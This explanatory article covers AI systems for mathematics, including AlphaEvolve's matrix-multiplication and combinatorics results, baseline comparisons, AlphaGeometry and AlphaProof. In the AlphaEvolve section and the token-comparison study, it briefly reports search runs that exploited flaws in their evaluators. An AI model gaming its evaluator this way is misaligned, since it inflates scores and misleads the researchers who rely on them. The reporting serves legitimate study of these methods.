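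Further work has made the method more practical. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 other operations, such as additions, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives one with better numerical accuracy. This work required only the method's list of coefficients, not AlphaEvolve or its models. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem. Solutions must have exact coefficients, not decimals, so that rounding error can't affect the check.

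### The exponent of matrix multiplication

For very large matrices, the key measure is the exponent $\omega$, the smallest number for which two $n\times n$ matrices can be multiplied in roughly $n^{\omega}$ operations. Applying the 48-multiplication method recursively shows that $\omega$ is at most about 2.79. More elaborate constructions had already shown that it is at most 2.371339, although they are useless at practical sizes.

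In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent $\omega$ to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). A theorem turns any valid setting of certain parameters into a bound on $\omega$, and the team found a way to optimize about 7 million parameters, where earlier work had handled 25,000. Their own optimization program lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then edited that program and increased the total improvement to 0.000162, so its edits produced about 40 percent of the gain. Each test of a new version took about five hours on one graphics processor. A separate program confirmed the bound with exact fractions.

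On 6 October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the record to 2.37115924 with established optimization techniques and no evolutionary search. OpenAI then proved that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25, starting from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of better parameters for the old construction. That improvement was about 750 times as large as the one AlphaEvolve had contributed to. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an explicit algorithm for the same bound, though the constants in its running time are enormous. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's next result, a partly machine-checked proof from 24 November that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

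Dupont and colleagues had predicted that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. AlphaEvolve's score measured progress within an existing construction, and improving that score would not have led to a different construction.

### Searching for an object, or for a rule

In the first study, Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for an object with the best possible value of some quantity. It matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. Many of the matched results were probably already optimal. One improvement was to the kissing number problem, which asks for the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Some other gains were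 tiny, such as lowering the upper bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner extended the experiments to 67 problems and published the failures as well as the successes. Wagner had earlier refuted graph conjectures with a small neural network. The team used AlphaEvolve in two modes, which they call search and generalizer.

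In search mode, each evolved program is itself a search method. It starts from the best object found so far and runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds. Its score is the quality of the best object it produces. One call to the language model is slow and uses a lot of compute, but the resulting program can search through millions of candidates using little compute. Programs that make large changes do best early in a run, while later ones specialize in small refinements. The final object may come from a chain of different programs, none of which could have found it from scratch.

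In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looks for one program that solves the problem for every size $n$. The evaluator runs each program on many sizes and combines the scores, so a trick that works only for $n = 11$ adds little to the score. The team found that showing AlphaEvolve its best solutions only for small $n$ led to more general programs than showing it everything.

AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known object in most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several, but in some cases it failed to match the literature. It did best when small improvements to an object produced small improvements in the score. For example, in a problem that asks for cylinders that all touch each other, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of touching cylinders, because it also improved as the cylinders got closer. Runs sometimes drifted toward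 trivial solutions, and some exploited flaws in the evaluator.

A search for objects can also settle most of these questions in only one direction. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number is at least 593, but failing to find an arrangement of 594 doesn't prove that none exists. The team concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

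### From a pattern to a proof

A program that works for a hundred values of $n$ may still fail for the next one. The team's work on the finite-field Kakeya problem shows how they dealt with this. Each point in a finite-field space has coordinates that are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, with arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, so the three-dimensional space has $p^3$ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find how few points such a set can have.

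AlphaEvolve, in generalizer mode, found a construction for all primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It has

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points, so for $p=5$ it uses 53 of the 125. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and an unspecified further term that grows at most in proportion to $p$, so the improvement is small.

The team then gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Deep Think derived the formula and a proof that the construction works. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, a check that would have exposed many mistakes. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, then turned the proof into Lean code that the Lean kernel could check, so nobody had to trust any of the three systems.

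This worked because the proof was long but elementary. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found a construction, and Deep Think's proof connected it to elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory. AlphaProof could not formalize that proof. The team also had no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so it had to check the argument by hand, as it did in five dimensions. The four-dimensional construction was close to a published one, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper.

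### A hint about what is possible

Nikodym sets are closely related to Kakeya sets. In two dimensions, a set $N$ is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to $N$. The goal is to make the set as small as possible. When the number of coordinate values $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of sets with about $q^2-q^{3/2}$ points.

Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. The team then repeated the experiment and stated in the prompt that a set of the better size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and later found several different constructions that matched the known size. For $q=101^2$, ignoring constant factors, the sets found without the hint leave out about 94,000 points, and those found with it leave out about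 1,030,000.

The hint gave a size but no method. It may have made the model abandon an approach that could never reach that size, or it may have led the model to recall a published construction from its training data. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the model and evaluator were the same in both runs, so the first run's failure was poor evidence about what the system could do.

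Across the whole study, AlphaEvolve also always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and an insightful suggestion in the prompt almost always improved the result. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Nikodym construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyze, but the team found a better one by simplifying it by hand.

### Cost and choice of model

Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The team measured running costs on an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. They compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still much better value, and beating the published bound with it cost a few dollars.

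That did not carry over to harder problems such as Nikodym sets, where the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that occasionally called a weaker model sometimes did better than runs that used only strong ones. The team attributes this to the variety a weaker model adds, even though its ideas are worse on average. Running up to 20 searches in parallel found good results sooner than running two, but took more model calls in total.

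### Data centres, chips and customers

The first engineering problem that Novikov and colleagues describe is a version of the bin packing that FunSearch had worked on. Google's data centres must assign jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that scores each machine for an incoming job. If the job would take a fraction $c$ of the machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the score is

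$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when $c=m$, so the function tends to give higher scores to machines where the job would use equal shares of both resources. A machine where the job would take 20 percent of each scores −2.4, while one where it would take 10 percent of the processors and 40 percent of the memory scores −4.75. The team evolved the function in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it throughout Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

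AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications in the training of Gemini. This made the multiplications 23 percent faster on average and shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve sped up a core part of a language model's attention computation by 32 percent. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though other design tools later found the same saving independently.

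In all four projects, something other than the performance score ensured correctness. The scheduler's function only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the new way of dividing matrices doesn't change the underlying operation. Engineers confirmed that the attention code and the circuit were correct.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, adds results outside computing infrastructure. Changes to a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. On a power-grid problem, a neural network found a workable solution in more than 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent. Within computing infrastructure, Google's database system Spanner now writes 20 percent less excess data.

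Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of a training pipeline after testing nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4 percent over a heavily optimized baseline. These figures compare new code with old code, so they do not show whether a simpler search with the same model and evaluator would have done as well.

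### Does the evolution help?

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but programmers have built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling has the model write many programs and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling has the model write a batch, then shows it a random selection of the programs that ran, without favouring the better ones, and has it write another batch.

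Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows six of the nine problems and includes AlphaEvolve's published values for reference, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
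|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

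ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little. In the last row, all the methods reached 0.3521, which looked like a limit. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482 on the same budget. The gain from this change was 19 times the gain AlphaEvolve had made over the earlier record of 0.3523. Prompts also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

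Equal effort is also hard to define. Researchers often give each method the same number of candidate programs, but an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and so takes more computation to process. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Across 600 runs on five tasks, an evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as an independent one. When they compared the methods at equal tokens and removed programs that had exploited the evaluator, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

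The other three comparisons, where evolution led by 23 to 28 percent, all concerned the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, editing a good program kept improving the score for a long time. Evolution's lead may be larger in longer runs, because its scores were still rising at the end of the comparison, while those of independent sampling had nearly stopped rising.

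This helps to explain why Novikov and colleagues found that evolution mattered. They tested it on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, where good solutions seem to need many successive improvements. The 48-multiplication program took 15 edits, and none of the $20 searches came close to 593 spheres. Evolution adds little on problems where a strong model can write a good program at the first attempt. Even in long runs, much of the late progress may be routine. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), a study of such runs, reports that on mathematical problems, automatically tuning the numerical settings of one intermediate program often matched or beat the final result.

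Stronger models can sometimes find new results without the loop. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) assembled 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, each found three new results when prompted directly, but most leading models solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems.

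## How did AlphaGeometry learn from problems it made itself?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve left their language models unchanged and relied on scores that reward small improvements. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which appeared in January 2024, has no such score because it proves theorems in plane geometry, where an attempt either ends in a proof or does not. Instead, its language model learned which points to add to a figure by training on 100 million theorems that a program had generated.

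Language models for theorem proving had mostly learned from human proofs in a form that a computer can check, but too few such proofs existed in geometry to train AlphaGeometry this way. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, explain that Lean still needed a lot of groundwork before anyone could state most olympiad geometry problems in it. Specialized geometry languages existed, but they could not express many human proofs, such as those that use complex numbers.

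### The missing point

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that its angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry's deduction program finds no proof from AB = AC alone. But if we add the midpoint D of BC, then BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three pairs of sides match, so the triangles' angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

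The point D is an auxiliary construction, an object that is absent from the problem but helps to prove it. Choosing one is the hard step. With a fixed set of points, a program can apply every rule to every combination of points until nothing new appears. But it could go on adding points forever, because each new midpoint or intersection allows more. Researchers have studied how to choose these constructions since the first geometry provers of 1959, and before AlphaGeometry their programs relied on hand-written rules of thumb.

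### The symbolic engine

The deduction program, or symbolic engine, has two parts. The first is a deductive database, which holds rules of the form "if X, then Y" and applies them wherever they fit. The second does algebra. It writes an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, and a ratio as the difference between the logarithms of two lengths, so that equal angles and equal ratios become linear equations. It can then find all the equalities that follow from them. Trinh and colleagues give this example:

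$$a-b=b-c,\qquad d-c=a-d,\qquad b-c=c-e.$$

The first equation says that $a+c=2b$ and the second that $a+c=2d$, so $b=d$.

The two parts take turns, each using the other's new facts, until neither can add anything. This usually takes seconds, and at most a few minutes. The engine can also trace any fact back to a minimal set of facts that imply it. In the example, $b=d$ needs only the first two equations. This traceback let the team turn random figures into problems with solutions.

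### From random figures to training examples

First, a program builds a random figure one step at a time, for instance by taking the centre of a triangle already in it, so that its conditions cannot contradict each other. Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of starting facts this way, without using any problems written by people. The engine then deduces everything it can about each figure.

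Any deduced fact can serve as the conclusion of a theorem. The traceback finds the premises needed to deduce it, and the program drops the rest. The remaining premises and the conclusion form a problem, and the recorded deductions form its proof.

The program then looks for objects that the proof uses but the statement does not need. In a triangle ABC, for example, let H be the point where the perpendiculars from B to AC and from C to AB cross. To prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, the engine uses the points D and E where these two perpendiculars meet the sides. The right angles there put B, C, D and E on one circle and A, D, H and E on another, and comparing angles in the two circles gives the result. The theorem's statement does not need D or E, so the program moves them from the premises into the proof, where they become examples of auxiliary constructions.

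Some of these points are unnecessary. The program removes them by discarding different subsets of the added points and rerunning the engine to see whether it still reaches the conclusion.

As with AlphaTensor's training data, the answer is generated before the problem. The engine can find a proof without insight when D and E are already in the figure. Hiding them creates a problem that takes insight to solve and whose answer is already known.

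The team ran 100,000 parallel processes for 72 hours and generated about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million were unique. About 9 million of the unique proofs contained at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps. None of the 30 olympiad problems in the main test appeared in the data, although nearly 20 problems from an easier collection did.

### Training and solving

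The language model was small, with 151 million weights, and had no earlier training on human text. Trinh and colleagues first trained it on all 100 million examples, each written as premises, conclusion and proof, and then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry first runs the engine on the problem as stated. If that fails, the model proposes one construction, such as "D is the midpoint of BC", and the engine tries again with the new point. The system explores many sequences of constructions at once with beam search. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model extends each sequence in 32 ways, and the search keeps the 512 sequences to which the model assigns the highest probability. The engine only has to report whether it reached the conclusion, so the system needs no graded score.

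The engine derived every training proof, so nobody had to write or grade them. AlphaGeometry's skill at choosing points is in the model's weights, whereas FunSearch's gains ended up in a short program. A proof shows which points the model added and how the engine used them, but not why the model chose them.

### Results on olympiad problems

The main test used 30 problems set between 2000 and 2022 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The deductive rules alone solved 7, and adding algebra raised this to 14. Adding constructions suggested by GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, raised the total to 15, while using hand-written rules of thumb instead raised it to 18. With the trained model, the system solved 25. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem.

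The system solved only 21 problems without the first stage of training, even though 91 percent of the proofs in that stage contain no auxiliary constructions. Trinh and colleagues take this to mean that the model chooses better points once it has learned what the engine can deduce. The system solved 23 problems without the second stage, and 21 with either a fifth of the training data or a beam size of 8 instead of 512.

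AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems from the 2000 contest and both from 2015, and a coach of the United States team recommended full marks for those proofs. For a 2004 problem, the traceback showed that the proof never used one of the premises, so the system had proved a more general theorem than the one it was given.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, so they credit it with 24. A step in the proof for Problem 1 of 2020 holds only if the points M, N and E lie on one line, which the proof never establishes. The engine is a specialized program with many rules, and no small kernel like Lean's checks its finished proofs. The same kind of engine produced the training data, so the correctness of each example also depends on the engine's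 code. An occasional faulty example probably does little harm in training, but a faulty final proof leaves the problem unsolved.

### AlphaGeometry 2

The first system's language could express 66 percent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 raised this to 88 percent, as Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. The new language covers moving points, linear equations between angles or lengths, and problems whose answer is a value.

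The new engine can also give one point two names. Suppose the task is to prove that the intersection X of two lines lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where the first line meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on the second line. Since the two lines cross only once, X and X′ must be the same point, so X lies on the circle. The first engine could not make this argument. The new engine is also faster. On 25 problems that the engine cannot solve alone, it takes about 3.4 seconds on average to make every deduction it can, compared with nearly 20 minutes for the old one.

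The team trained new models, based on Google's Gemini, on about 300 million generated theorems. The random figures were up to twice as large as before, and half of the examples contained auxiliary constructions. The models also receive more information when they propose a point: the facts the engine has already proved, the additional facts it could prove if the goal were true, and other relations that appear to hold when it measures the diagram. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

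AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems that the team made from all the IMO's geometry questions between 2000 and 2024. The first AlphaGeometry solved 27, and an average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2's language still could not express six of the eight unsolved problems, and the other two need advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks.

AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof together achieved a silver-medal result at the 2024 contest, with AlphaGeometry 2 solving the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that this took 19 seconds after people had translated the problem. The proof needed an extra point E on the line from B to the centre I of the triangle's inscribed circle, chosen so that the angle AEB is a right angle. This point creates pairs of similar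 triangles that connect the two angles in the problem.

### How much does the trained model contribute?

Without the language model, AlphaGeometry 2's engine solves 16 of the 50 problems. The models need a lot of search to raise that number. Of 26 problems that require auxiliary constructions, the system solved two using only the model's most likely output and nine using 32 samples. Chervonyi and colleagues found that a model already trained on mathematical texts did no better than one trained from scratch on the generated theorems. The model's skill with constructions therefore seems to come mainly from those theorems.

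Algebra offers another way to improve on an engine, without a trained model. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, gives the points coordinates, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and uses algebra to test whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems, but Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that it solved 15, all but one within five seconds on a laptop. Together with AlphaGeometry's engine, it solved 21 without any language model. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, which brought the two systems' combined total to 27. However, it does not produce a proof people can follow.

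Duan and colleagues replaced the language model more directly. Their system, HAGeo, draws the figure with numerical coordinates and looks for coincidences. For example, if the midpoint of two points happens to lie on a circle already in the figure, that midpoint becomes a candidate. In each of up to 4,096 attempts, the system randomly chooses up to six candidates and runs the engine. It solved 28 of the 30 problems. Even a version that chose points at random, without looking for coincidences, solved 25.

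Two systems with trained models allow a further comparison. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, which used statistics from 196 human olympiad problems to guide how it generated new ones. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on only 100,000 generated problems. The table shows how many of the same 30 problems each system solved.

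| System | Engine alone | Random points | Hand-written rules | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | – | 18 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 15 | – | – | 30 |
| HAGeo | 15 | 25 | 28 | – |
| TongGeometry | 18 | – | – | 30 |
| Euclid-Omni | 16 | – | – | 22 |

Adding random points let HAGeo's engine solve ten more problems, while the trained model let AlphaGeometry's engine solve eleven more, or ten without the faulty proof. A score of 25 out of 30 is weak evidence of learned insight, since a fast engine can reach it with random guesses. The model may still have chosen points better than chance, however. HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and has stronger rules, and Duan and colleagues did not test AlphaGeometry's model with their own engine.

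The 30 problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 others with difficulty ratings. With roughly equal numbers of engine runs, AlphaGeometry solved 177, random points solved 204, and the hand-written rules solved 263. AlphaGeometry used a beam of 16 instead of 512 to fit the available hardware, which probably lowered its score. Even with four times as many attempts, the hand-written rules solved only 9 of the 65 hardest problems.

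Li and colleagues tested the effect of training more cleanly, because they kept the engine fixed. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each raised the total from 16 to 17 when prompted for constructions, while the specially trained model raised it to 22. Li and colleagues did not test random points.

On 225 other olympiad problems, TongGeometry's engine alone solved 101 and the full system solved 183. AlphaGeometry's model raised its engine's total by less, from 74 to 102. The problems came from the same human collection that had guided TongGeometry's data, which may have favoured it, although none were in its training set. Still, TongGeometry's gain of 82 problems is hard to explain if its model's suggestions were no better than chance.

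### From specialized systems to general models

Specialized systems continued to improve in 2025. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, which trained on 230 million generated problems and solved 43 of the 50 IMO problems. Seed-Geometry also solved the geometry problem from the 2025 contest in two seconds, after people had translated it.

InternGeometry reached 44 with a different approach, described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It started from a general language model with 32 billion weights that reasons in ordinary language. The model can suggest intermediate claims as well as new points, and the engine checks the claims and returns the results to the model. The model can call the engine 200 times in one attempt and make 256 attempts per problem. Removing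 the intermediate claims made the results much worse.

InternGeometry was trained on only 13,000 geometry examples, compared with AlphaGeometry 2's 300 million. About 7,000 came from existing problems, and the rest were generated to match the model's ability as it improved. The general model it started from had already learned from a great deal of human text, so these examples were not its only source of geometry. AlphaGeometry's training had excluded such human knowledge.

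In February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, solved none of the 50 problems. In July, as Liu recounts, newer general models from OpenAI and Google worked in ordinary language and solved the first five of the six problems at that year's IMO, including the geometry problem. A geometry engine was therefore no longer essential, but people still had to grade the proofs because neither an engine nor a kernel had checked them. *MechGeo* (2026) translates geometry problems into Lean and proves them there, so that the kernel can check the proofs.

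## How did AlphaProof learn to prove theorems, and what came after it?

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems outside geometry, writes its proofs in Lean. Its network learns to score a partial proof by estimating how many steps remain, whereas FunSearch's developers had no clear way to score one. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof adapts the design of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

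### A million problems, 80 million statements

Training a theorem prover requires many different statements to prove, and people had written far fewer of these in Lean than in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start the training. The model then trained on problems that already had a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof, using limited compute, tried to prove each translation equivalent to the correct one. Translations that passed were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

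The finished translator wrote many versions of each problem, turning about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. A large share of these were probably mistranslations. In a test on 50 IMO problems, experts accepted 60 percent of its translations overall, 81 percent in algebra and 33 percent in combinatorics.

A wrong translation can still be a useful exercise, because proving or disproving it teaches the network to reason in Lean even if it doesn't match the original problem. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. If the translation drops "greater than 2", the statement becomes false, because 2 is an even prime. AlphaProof can disprove it with that example, and Lean checks the disproof as strictly as it would check a proof. The mismatch would matter only if someone took the result as an answer to the original problem.

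### Learning from proofs and disproofs

The network has 3 billion weights. It trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a scheduling program chose a statement for each attempt and decided at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. Only proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted became new training data.

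The scheduler favoured new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It rarely returned to statements AlphaProof proved every time or never solved, and it dropped any that AlphaProof had disproved. Repeated failures on a statement raised the budget for the next attempt, from 250 search steps to at most 16,000, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues.

The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 more, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof had settled most of its training statements and needed less search on problems it had never seen. The final network solved about 30 percent of past IMO problems with 300 search steps per problem, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

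### A small proof and how the search finds it

Here is a Lean proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```lean
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Each line after the first is a tactic. The `intro` tactic gives the name `h` to the assumption that P and Q are true, which leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The `constructor` tactic splits that goal into two, Q and P. The right half of `h` proves the first and the left half proves the second. If the network suggested `exact h.left` for the first goal, Lean would report an error and the search would drop the suggestion.

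At each point, the network takes the current assumptions and goals as input, suggests six tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. The search tries the tactics in Lean and builds a tree of the resulting states. At most states, one successful tactic is enough. But when a tactic such as `constructor` splits a goal, the search has to prove every part, so it marks that point as an AND node.

AlphaProof loses one point per tactic, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. The proof above contains four tactics, but its longest branch has three, so it scores −3. Replacing everything after `intro` with the single tactic `simp [h]` also works and scores −2. Counting only the longest branch also favours even splits. Splitting a goal into two parts of five steps each scores better than splitting it into parts of one and nine steps, although the total is the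 same.

To decide where to search next, AlphaProof chooses the tactic $a$ at state $s$ with the largest value of

$$0.99^{\,d-1}+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Here $d$ is the estimated number of steps left after the tactic, so the first term favours tactics that seem close to a proof. $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the tactic. The second term shrinks as that count grows, so the search also tries less-explored tactics, and $c(s)$ sets the term's weight. $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network assigns to the tactic. With the published setting $\tau=200$, it has little effect on the formula, because a tactic with a probability of 1 percent gets nearly the same weight as one with 50 percent. The network's preferences among tactics therefore affect the search mainly through which tactics it suggests.

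At an AND node, the search reverses the first term so that it works on the part that looks hardest. If that part can't be proved, the search has wasted little effort on the easier ones. Once the search finds a complete proof, ordinary Lean software checks the whole file again and confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Some tactics do far more work than those in the example. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO asks for a proof that

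$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d<1$$

whenever $a\ge b\ge c\ge d>0$ and the four numbers add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in full, has two steps. The first applies Mathlib's inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means. The second calls a tactic for nonlinear inequalities and gives it a few expressions to combine.

### Training on variants of one problem

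For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem, a method that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem in Lean, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. Another program systematically changes the assumptions and the goal. The most promising variants are then used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total.

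AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original problem. Lean gives no partial credit for coming close to a proof of the hard problem, so rewards for complete proofs of easier variants partly substitute for a graded score. Some variants may be false or useless, but they cannot put an invalid proof into the training data because Lean checks every result.

The table shows the percentage of problems AlphaProof solved on three benchmarks. miniF2F contains mostly high-school competition problems. The IMO set has 258 past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam set has 189 problems from the leading North American contest for undergraduates.

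| Method | Computing per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier result on the Putnam set was 5.3 percent, so even two minutes of search was a large advance. The benefit of test-time training is harder to judge, because its largest budget was 1,000 times that of the longest plain search. On the IMO set, plain search gained about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, 500 TPU-days of search would reach about 56 percent, close to the 58 percent with test-time training. Search may well level off before that point, but the table does not separate the effect of training from that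 of extra computing.

AlphaProof's success rate also varied widely by subject. At the largest compute budget, it solved 76 percent of the IMO problems in number theory and 73 percent in algebra, but only 20 percent in combinatorics.

### The 2024 olympiad

The team froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the 2024 IMO. Once the problems were public, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had advised that the system's ability to solve the problems mattered, not its ability to translate them. In a side test, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five.

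Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with a certain property. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each answer. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 percent of those to Problem 6.

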